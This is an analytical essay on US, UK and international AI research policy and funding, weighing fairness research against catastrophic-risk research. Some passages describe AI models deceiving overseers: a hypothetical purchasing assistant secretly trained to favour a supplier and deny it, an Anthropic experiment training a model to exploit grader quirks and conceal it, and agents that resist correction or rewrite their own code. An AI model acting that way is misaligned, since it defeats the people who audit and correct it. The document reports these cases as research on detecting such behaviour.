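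In July 2024 Cruz added an amendment to a Senate bill. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) called it a "no woke AI" amendment. According to Transformer, it would have stopped federal agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A year later, the Senate dropped Cruz's plan to limit state AI laws. PBS reported that he blamed, among others, groups that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI".

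The critics' favorite example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 drew Black, Asian and Native American men when users asked for a Founding Father. CBS News reports that Sacks has drawn attention to it. These historically false images resulted from an attempt to correct a bias. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

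Gao, Jiang and Yan found a preference for Black and female names in most newer models. This also gives the critics some support, since it suggests that efforts to make models fair can go too far. But it is a poor argument for ending fairness research, because fairness researchers discovered the problem.

### Misinformation research and censorship

To build software that detects misinformation, researchers need thousands of examples that people have labeled true or false. On a disputed question, the labels reflect the labelers' opinions, and a platform that uses the software can apply those opinions to millions of posts. If the government paid for the software, officials may have gained influence over speech that the First Amendment bars them from exercising directly.

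In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, the Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman argues that this has already happened. She cites a February 2024 report in which her House subcommittee accused NSF of giving universities and nonprofits multimillion-dollar grants for tools to censor speech "at scale", and of hiding its role. The subcommittee's most damaging evidence was a pitch in which a University of Michigan team offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

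Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with bipartisan support to protect national security. In a related warning, a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee accuses the Biden administration of turning the agency into a censor of social media and predicts that officials will try the same with AI. If that account is right, it should also worry supporters of security institutes, since a narrow mandate would not prevent an institute from straying from its purpose.

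The evidence is stronger for the grants than for the AI Safety Institute. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked NIST for two years of the institute's records containing words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF 2025). The request shows that the group was suspicious, but it isn't evidence that the institute did anything wrong. The joint tests that the institute published in late 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

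Even the Michigan quotation needs careful reading, because companies, not NSF, decided which posts to remove. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused them harm. The Court did not decide whether such pressure was lawful. A reasonable person could conclude that NSF should fund studies of how falsehoods spread but not tools that help platforms act on them.

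### Catastrophe, large firms and China

The critics' complaint about catastrophic risk mostly concerns regulation. A safety test costs a startup about as much as it costs Google. If the price is $5 million, Google can easily afford it, but a company with $20 million in the bank may give up. A large firm that warns of danger and asks for rules could therefore be seeking protection from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

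Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules are "for the benefit of the incumbent". Sacks later accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Cruz had similarly complained in 2024 that wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies "hype up" their inventions. The bill before his committee would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent, and Transformer noted that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill.

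Cruz also told the committee that requiring environmental assessments of every innovation would be "a really certain way to surrender to China". The committee rejected that amendment. The broader argument is that careful American rules will protect nobody if China builds the most powerful systems first.

The evidence for these arguments is mixed. The Biden order's reporting rule applied only above a computing threshold that no publicly known model had reached, so it cost startups nothing. Not all large firms want testing, either. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump in May 2026 not to sign an order on testing. And Tech Brew points out that China already requires companies to get regulators' approval before launching a model, so a review before release can't by itself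 decide the race between China and the United States.

A grant to study deception costs a startup nothing, so the argument applies to research only if findings and voluntary guidance later become rules, as critics worry they will. This does happen. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered a legal defense to companies that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That is a reason to watch how legislators use the research, but only a weak reason not to do it.

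### Who rejects which agenda

In 2024 Cruz opposed both agendas. Besides his amendment on equity, he tried to remove the bill's section establishing the institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper. MeriTalk quotes him calling it a "radical AI Safety Institute" and complaining that political appointees and large technology companies would control it. He also objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, whose list of risks included misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases".

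Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a narrower criticism in July 2025. He said "we kind of lost our way" in running "x-risk evals", or tests for existential risk, and that NIST should go back to measurement science. He still wanted NIST to measure AI models.

Other Republicans reject fairness and misinformation research but take dangerous capabilities seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, and he kept the institute under another name. Three Republican senators, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, co-sponsored the bill that Cruz attacked. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposes diversity programs, joined a Democratic colleague in proposing mandatory federal testing of advanced AI. In October, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon signed a call to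 prohibit the development of superintelligence.

A scientist who studies deception by AI models can find allies in both parties, but one who studies discrimination will find far fewer among Republicans, unless the work is about models that favor minorities.

### What the 2025 documents require

Trump's January 2025 order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defined neither phrase. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and told agencies to identify Biden-era actions that hindered that aim, then suspend, revise or rescind them. An official could cite the order to justify ending either a program on fairness or a program on catastrophic risk.

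In March, NIST sent members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium a new research agreement that affected both agendas, as WIRED first reported. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told the scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives and put new emphasis on reducing ideological bias. The earlier agreement had encouraged them to identify and fix discriminatory behavior related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. The consortium had more than 280 founding members, so the change reached many laboratories, though it covered only their work with NIST.

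The AI Action Plan of July 23 was more selective. In the plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House instructed NIST to "eliminate references" to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. Catastrophic risk is not on that list. The White House also admitted in the plan that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed the research on interpretability and control that became AI Forge.

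"Bias" and "fairness" are not on the list either. NIST could delete the framework's passage on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion and keep "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The 2020 statute that directs NIST to define fairness and bias would support that choice. Nobody outside the agency knows yet what it will do. In August 2026 the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was "in progress". No revised framework appears to have come out by early December, more than 16 months after the instruction.

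The consortium's name lost the word "safety" in May 2026, but some of the old subjects survived. NIST restarted the task group on chemical and biological security. Another group, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. Its purpose is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models, so misinformation is apparently still an acceptable research topic when the people who might be misled are analysts.

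### From unequal treatment to political slant

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which shows most clearly how the meaning of "bias" changed. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

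NIST's own 2022 guidance, Special Publication 1270, traced some AI bias to institutions that disadvantage a group in their normal operation, which is close to what many people mean by systemic racism. Three years later, the government was listing such ideas as examples of bias, so a chatbot that taught this explanation as fact might now count as ideologically biased.

The two meanings also need different tests. Researchers test for discrimination by comparing how a model treats two people. To test for slant, they compare its answer with the one a neutral party would give, so someone has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

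The old meaning did not disappear entirely. The order's definition of DEI ends with "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", and Trump promised AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" when he signed it, according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. A model that marks down white or male applicants would plainly violate that standard, as would one that marks down Black or female applicants, if officials apply the words evenly. But when Sacks told reporters which ideology the White House had in mind, he said "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

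### How researchers measure slant

Researchers can avoid having to define neutrality by asking the public whether a model's answers seem slanted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans judge which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company, xAI, had the second-highest perceived slant, despite his promises of neutrality.

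When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted. So Sacks was right that there was something to fix, and developers could fix at least part of it. But when the evidence on a question favors one side, an accurate answer may look partisan. The models tested are also more than a year old, and companies have since retrained theirs with the complaint about slant in mind.

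Another approach copies the résumé test. In November 2025 Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed in political direction, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checked whether they helped with both equally thoroughly and willingly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96%, Anthropic's two models on 94% and 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, so small differences mean little. People can run this test without knowing the right answer, but they still have to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, since few people would want equally good essays for and against a flat Earth.

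Government censorship is easier to measure, because the censor's official positions are public. Testers can also check answers on subjects such as the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 against established facts. The Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A CAISI evaluation published in September 2025 found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison.

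That doesn't carry over easily to abortion or gun control, where Americans disagree about values as much as facts. CAISI appears to have published no comparable study of partisan slant in American models. It may also publish less in future, because officials have reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to those reports in a letter released in June 2026 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let the center continue, and cited its work on DeepSeek as a service to American companies.

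### Whether a government can order neutrality

Critics of the administration say an order to be neutral is itself political. A commentary from Brookings likened the policy to top-down censorship, and a critic quoted by Axios called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard". Lawfare argues on technical grounds that developers favor some views whenever they choose training data, whether they mean to or not, because a language model's answers depend on how often different views appear in that data.

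The administration has a better reply than many critics acknowledge. In the order, Trump said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and he applied the rules only to models that federal agencies buy. Like any customer, the government may choose what it buys. The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, which is a narrower demand than perfect balance. It exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The order also tells officials to allow for technical limits and avoid overly detailed requirements.

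The order still has two problems. It names only ideas associated with the left, so a vendor can easily guess which mistakes will lose it a contract, and it makes a vendor that breaks the terms pay to remove its model. Companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so one that fears losing federal business may change what ordinary users read. Hageman objects to the same mechanism in the misinformation grants.

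The government's treatment of xAI is a test of its even-handedness. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and the company apologized. Within about a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three rivals. That was before the order, which also allows exceptions for national security systems. But in September, two months after the order, the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency. Lawfare concludes that the administration seems to accept certain biases. One company is weak evidence for that, and xAI had changed Grok's instructions by September, but it is hard to imagine officials forgiving an equally bad failure in the other direction so quickly.

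The critics have a stronger argument when they say that researchers can measure discrimination without ideology. Chouldechova's conflict arises when two groups differ in the outcome the software predicts. In a paired résumé test, the applicants are identical except for their names, so p is the same for both by design and the conflict does not arise. Researchers who think systemic racism is a myth should get the same result from the test as those who think it explains everything. The phrases that Transformer quoted from Cruz's amendment do not distinguish this kind of test from demands for equal outcomes, so an agency could have read "equity assessments" to include both.

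Researchers still choose which groups to compare and what to recommend afterward, as defenders of the amendment can point out. Those choices are a reason to publish the data and include comparisons that conservatives care about, such as religion or military service, but they don't make the measured gap a matter of opinion.

### The administration's turn in 2026

The administration's stance on advanced AI changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Sacks, the leading opponent of regulation, had left the White House in late March. Tech Brew reports that Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took over his role and that people saw them as more security-minded.

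By early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was saying that companies should release future AI systems only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) reports that CAISI agreed that week with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. She notes that officials justified the testing by citing immediate threats to national security and said much less about ethics or existential danger.

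The reversal divided the president's supporters. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner warned that if the White House gave up light-touch regulation now, it would probably impose harsher rules as models improved. Kahn found that much of Trump's political base favored regulation. On May 21 Trump called off signing an order on testing, saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China.

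Trump signed a version of his AI order without ceremony on June 2. Companies may volunteer their most advanced models for a government security review of up to 30 days before release, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

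Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but applied the conservative critique to it. He pointed out that the director of the National Security Agency would have wide discretion over which models qualified for scrutiny, and that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against a company it disliked. He named Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract. Cruz had feared that political officials would control a safety institute under Biden, and the same risk exists under any president.

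In the autumn the administration moved a little further. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on September 29, the day of the renaming order. *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026), a summary on the technology site Slashdot, lists independent audits among the accord's voluntary standards, along with safeguards to keep AI systems from hacking technical systems. Those safeguards reflect concern about what a model might do as well as who might misuse it. Giella reports that on December 4 Trump praised the term "super intelligence" but said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for some care.

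Trump has shown no similar change of mind about discrimination. He has left the order on "woke" AI in place, and NIST still has instructions to remove DEI from its framework.

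## The case for funding both together

Some researchers think governments are wrong to treat present harms and catastrophic risk as competing priorities. They argue that the two agendas share methods, that their supporters want some of the same policies, and that both sides lose influence by quarrelling. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues took a mild version of this view when they denied that people had to choose between the two. Others want shared programs, conferences and tests, and began arguing for them several years before ChatGPT was released.

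### From two camps to four questions

In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described "two seemingly separate communities" of AI researchers. One worked on immediate problems and the other on longer-term, less certain ones. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to bridge the gap.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem because people used them to answer four different questions: how advanced the AI system is, and how far off, how certain, and how extreme its effects are. Each answer is a matter of degree, and someone can be at the "near" end on one question and the "far" end on another.

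Mixing up the questions has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on the systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

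Separating the questions also draws attention to the lasting effects of today's systems, which both camps tend to overlook. Suppose lenders' software turns down families in one part of a city for 20 years. Those families buy fewer homes and leave less to their children, and correcting the software afterward doesn't restore what they lost. A funding call for research on advanced AI would exclude this problem, and one for quick audits of software in use might too. Prunkl and Whittlestone do much of their work in this area, so they stand to benefit if it gets more attention, but the gap seems real.

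Clearer terms don't settle what to fund, because people who understand each other may still disagree about whether to help the worst-off first, how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two camps stop trying to settle those disagreements. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Governments with opposed philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

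They suggested four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from surveillance and manipulation. On publishing norms, one researcher may worry about criminals exploiting vulnerable people and another about the open release of far more capable systems. Both can support a rule that scientists consider misuse before they publish.

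Stix and Maas also argue from history that divided experts lose influence. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in the early 2000s and, on this account, missed a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Two or three cases can't prove much, and the anti-missile scientists had agreed on a few concrete goals, so their success is better evidence for narrow coalitions than for a research program that covers everything.

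The paper's warning that political moods might shift and make progress much harder has held up well. But its proposal has a difficulty, which is that agreement between two groups of researchers doesn't protect a subject from a government that rejects it. Stix and Maas called disinformation a natural subject for cooperation, and in 2025 it was among the first subjects the White House told NIST to remove from its risk framework.

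Stix and Maas acknowledge other weaknesses. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which leaves the choice to whoever reads the proposals. To avoid that, they want agreements tied to specific results, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

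### What counts as safety research

In July 2023 Science published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office under Biden. They argued that engineers can't make AI safe by themselves, because the harm a system does also depends on the people and institutions around it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for evidence that safety research was already broader than its reputation. They searched two databases of published research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential works. That gave them 2,783 candidates, of which 383 met their criteria.

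The review sorted its 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing on a corrupted image, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can follow. The smallest group, which included a few papers on existential risk, dealt with undesirable behavior, such as agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

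Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that keeps aircraft and power stations safe. They accept that existential risk deserves study, but think that equating it with the whole field can drive away researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety work involves, and give people who doubt the catastrophic scenarios a reason to resist safety measures in general.

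Their search partly determined that result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brought in many papers on noisy data whose authors may never have thought about this dispute. The search had no term for fairness, bias or discrimination, and none of the eight types is discrimination. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers that applied only to one narrow field, a rule that would probably have excluded Obermeyer's study of hospital software. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research is ordinary engineering, but much weaker evidence that the field already covers what Gebru and Bender care about.

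It probably also undercounts work on catastrophic risk. The search ended on November 1, 2023, and focused on peer-reviewed papers, but much of the research on deception first appears in preprints, company reports and online forums.

### One method, two problems

The technical case for joint funding is that tools built for one problem, such as probes, often work on the other. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability methods from safety research for the deep audits that ethics researchers want. Another such method, activation patching, locates the part of a model responsible for a difference between two answers.

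Researchers give the model two inputs that differ in one detail and record its activations on each. Then they run the second input again, but at one point in the model they replace its activations with those from the first. If the answer moves toward the first answer, the model was using information that passes through that point. The share of the difference that this explains is

r = (y₂* − y₂) / (y₁ − y₂)

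where y₁ and y₂ are the model's original scores for the two inputs and y₂* is the second score after the replacement.

Suppose a model that screens résumés gives the same résumé 74 points under a man's name and 66 under a woman's. Researchers copy the activations for the man's name from halfway through the model into the woman's version, and her score rises to 72. This closes 6 points of the 8-point gap, so r is 6/8, and information about the name at that point in the model explains three-quarters of the gap.

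Now suppose a purchasing assistant claims to judge bids only on price and quality, but someone has secretly trained it to favor one supplier and deny doing so. The researchers submit the same bid under two suppliers' names. It gets 81 points under the favored name and 61 under the other, and copying the activations raises the lower score to 77. That closes 16 points of the 20-point gap, so r is 80%. The model's denials don't affect the result, because the test doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its scores.

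Some people already do both kinds of research. Samuel Marks, who helped reduce bias in résumé screening by editing activations, also led a 2025 Anthropic experiment on concealed objectives. He and his colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only ask it questions failed.

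The overlap does not extend to the data. Anyone auditing a screener knows which details to change, because the law lists protected groups, but nobody has a list of the objectives a model might conceal. In the purchasing example, the researchers had to guess that the supplier's name mattered, and a model that concealed its objective better might favor that supplier only on large contracts or when it detected no sign of a test. Researchers therefore often practice on models in which they have planted flaws, though a tool that finds those flaws may miss ones that arise naturally. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international research agenda, compares this method to studying mice with induced diseases.

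The two problems also need different experts. Patching can show that a model uses a career break to mark down an applicant, but an employment lawyer or a labor economist has to judge whether that is fair. Investigating a concealed objective requires people who know how the company trained the model and can identify who could have tampered with it.

The remedies differ even more. An employer can correct the screener, or stop using it and reconsider the people it rejected. A company that finds a concealed objective has to check what else may be hidden, and may need to withdraw the model and cut off its access to other systems. Closing the measured gap would be a good result for the résumé screener, but the purchasing assistant might still be favoring its supplier in another way.

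A funder could pay once for a method that applies to both bias and catastrophic risk, but each would need its own test cases and its own experts who know what to do with the results.

### How separate the researchers are

Safety and ethics researchers work together less than the overlap in their methods would suggest. To measure how rarely they do, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

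Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by the terms it matched. About 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and built a network linking coauthors. To keep the network manageable, they left out anyone with only one paper.

One study reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the same-camp share to 90.7%.

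The 83.1% figure is hard to reconcile with another result from the same paper, that 51% of the authors in the network were "mixed", with matches on both sides. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with their own side, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, those percentages imply about 36 links across the divide and 77 between two ethics researchers. The 177 same-side links are 83.1% of the total of 213, which leaves no links for the mixed authors. The calculation seems to have either assigned each of them to a side or left them out, even though they are the people most likely to bridge the gap.

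Roytburg and Miller's other headline claim, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, is weaker. A connection is the shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The detailed results rank authors instead of papers, and the top 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so this result has little to do with the divide.

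Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% that random labels would produce. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

The labels are also rough. It is reasonable to count "interpretability" as a safety term and "algorithmic audit" as an ethics term, but "validation" also counts as a safety term, and almost any empirical paper might use it. On 225 papers that the researchers had labeled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model filtered the papers well, but the keywords still determined each paper's camp. Errors like these usually make groups look more mixed than they are, so the real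 separation could be greater.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and often duplicate conference papers. That sensibly avoided double counting, but it removed many of the papers that safety researchers read most. Co-authorship also can't show who learns from whose work. Specialists in any field mostly write with each other, so without a comparison to another pair of neighboring fields, nobody can say whether this split is unusually deep.

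They argue that it carries over into policy, and that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. The second claim is unfair to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which covered bias, but it fits the 2026 edition better.

They recommend joint conference tracks, review panels with members from both fields, and a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. A funding agency could adopt several of these. The benchmark is the best of these ideas because the two goals can conflict. A filter that blocks a larger share of dangerous requests might also refuse more harmless ones from people who write in a minority dialect, and neither camp's usual tests would necessarily catch that.

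### Two attempts at a shared agenda

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

No research item in the document deals with discrimination. Inequality appears once, in a list of subjects for field tests that also includes privacy, misinformation and mental health. This is partly because the participants limited themselves to technical research and concentrated on general-purpose AI, while the Dutch benefits model and the American hospital software were narrow systems. However, language models that screen résumés would have fallen within that scope.

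The topic in the *Singapore Consensus* closest to discrimination is how to build AI for people who disagree about what it should do. The paper suggests using voting theory to balance their preferences. That can help with disagreement, but it is a poor substitute for research on discrimination, because a majority can vote for a rule that hurts a minority.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries and led to a revised agenda in July, with much more on present harms. The contributors added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. They also grouped the most urgent research under seven headings for policymakers:

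- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and sexual imagery made without consent
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models that anyone can download
- loss of control

The third and fourth headings reflect events in the meantime. Unicef had reported that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within a year, and chatbots had encouraged vulnerable users' harmful beliefs and plans. Discrimination still had no heading of its own, but the contributors warned that technical ways of balancing people's values can distract from systematic bias and unequal power. Gebru and Bender have long made a similar argument.

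Almost every government wants to stop sexual images of children, but governments disagree about what counts as discrimination and what to do about it. Leaving out whatever one party contests may be a general drawback of agreements like those Stix and Maas proposed, since it is the easiest way to keep everyone involved. The technical scope could also explain the omission, and the contributors gave no reason for it.

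### Who would set the priorities

Agreeing on a long research agenda is easier than funding it. The contributors to the 2026 agenda acknowledged that they didn't all agree on how to rank its contents, but a funding agency has to rank its applicants. Britain's Alignment Project could fund only about one in 13 applications, even though its subject was fairly narrow. If it had also invited work on discrimination, its reviewers would have had to compare a better test for deception with an audit of welfare software, and the case for funding both together doesn't include a method for doing so.

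Each side also has reason to fear that a joint program would neglect its work. When ministers narrowed the British institute's remit, they dropped bias. For researchers who study catastrophic risk, the danger is a definition of safety that is too broad. Under one as broad as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's categories, a government could spend heavily on noisy data and almost nothing on the problem of systems that resist correction, and still truthfully say it was funding AI safety.

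Some people reject the idea that there is one field to reunite. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Bender's 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical" as an example of researchers questioning whether the AI safety community contributes anything of its own. Someone with that doubt has little reason to share a budget with that community.

Stix and Maas reply that they never proposed a merger. They think a variety of approaches is healthy and expect some projects to matter to only one side. A funder could act on this view by dividing a program into three parts. One would fund methods that both sides can use, with a mixed panel judging proposals. The other two would separately fund work on discrimination and work on loss of control, each with its own reviewers, so that neither side could take the other's share.

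Dividing the funding into set shares is a good answer to the fear of absorption, though a minister could later change the shares. It only partly answers the complaint about priorities, because somebody still has to decide how large each share should be.

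## How much each receives and whether they compete

No government publishes separate spending totals for research into discriminatory AI and research into catastrophic risk. Anyone who wants those totals has to work them out from agency budgets and the figures some programs announce, and decide which category each program belongs in.

In the summer of 2026, sources gave CAISI's annual budget as $10 million, $15 million, $20 million or $28 million, depending on whether they were reporting an appropriation, the money available, a proposed authorization or the president's request.

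| Body or program | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10M | Appropriation | Testing models, mainly for security risks |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2025–26 | $10M in all | One-time award from a federal technology fund | Tests and tools for federal agencies |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28M | Request | More testing, including of Chinese models |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027–32 | $20M a year | Proposed authorization | The same center, written into law |
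| NIST, all AI work | Fiscal 2026 | At least $55M | Appropriation | Research and measurement, including CAISI |
| NSF fairness program | 2019–22 | $20M | Planned total, part of it from Amazon | Discrimination and fairness |
| NSF safe systems program | 2023 | $10.9M | Awards, partly with private money | Systems that stay safe as they learn |
| TRAILS | Five years from 2023 | $20M | Award | Trust, participation and governance |
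| AI Forge | 2026 | Up to $1.5M per project | Solicitation | Interpretability, control, resistance to attack |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66M | Departmental allocation | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60M a year | Planned allocation | The same |
| UK AISI | Announced October 2026 | £120M extra | Budget announcement | The same |
| RAi UK | Five years from 2023 | £31M | Award | Responsible AI |
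| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Five years from 2024 | C$50M | Budget commitment | Research on and testing of advanced AI |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | Up to €9.08M | Call for tenders | Help with testing general-purpose models |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | From 2022 | S$50M | Award | Trustworthy technology, later AI safety |

Some of these sums overlap. CAISI's appropriation is part of NIST's $55 million. UK AISI's budget presumably covers its grant programs, such as the £5 million fund described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

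The British figures for future years are plans. DSIT, the department that UK AISI belongs to, called them a guide and reserved the right to move money between years and away from underperforming programs (DSIT, 2025). It planned £60 million a year for UK AISI to "maintain current operations", though this was 9% less than the year before, before adjusting for inflation. A year later, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how many years that covers, but if it covers the three years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year.

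Canada's institute gets C$10 million a year, somewhat less than CAISI. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, wanted outside help with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also with manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The EU pays for discrimination research separately, through its main research program, Horizon Europe. Two Horizon Europe projects, FINDHR and BIAS, study hiring software.

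Singapore's figure shows how imprecise these labels are. The government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University to work on subjects such as privacy protection, and two years later named it the country's AI safety institute. The centre's "digital trust" funding thus became AI safety funding without being reallocated.

### Why the totals depend on the classification

Much of this research applies to both bias and catastrophic risk, as interpretability does, or to neither, as with studies of how people regain trust after an AI failure. If an agency reports only one figure for "AI measurement", readers can't tell how it divides the money between the two.

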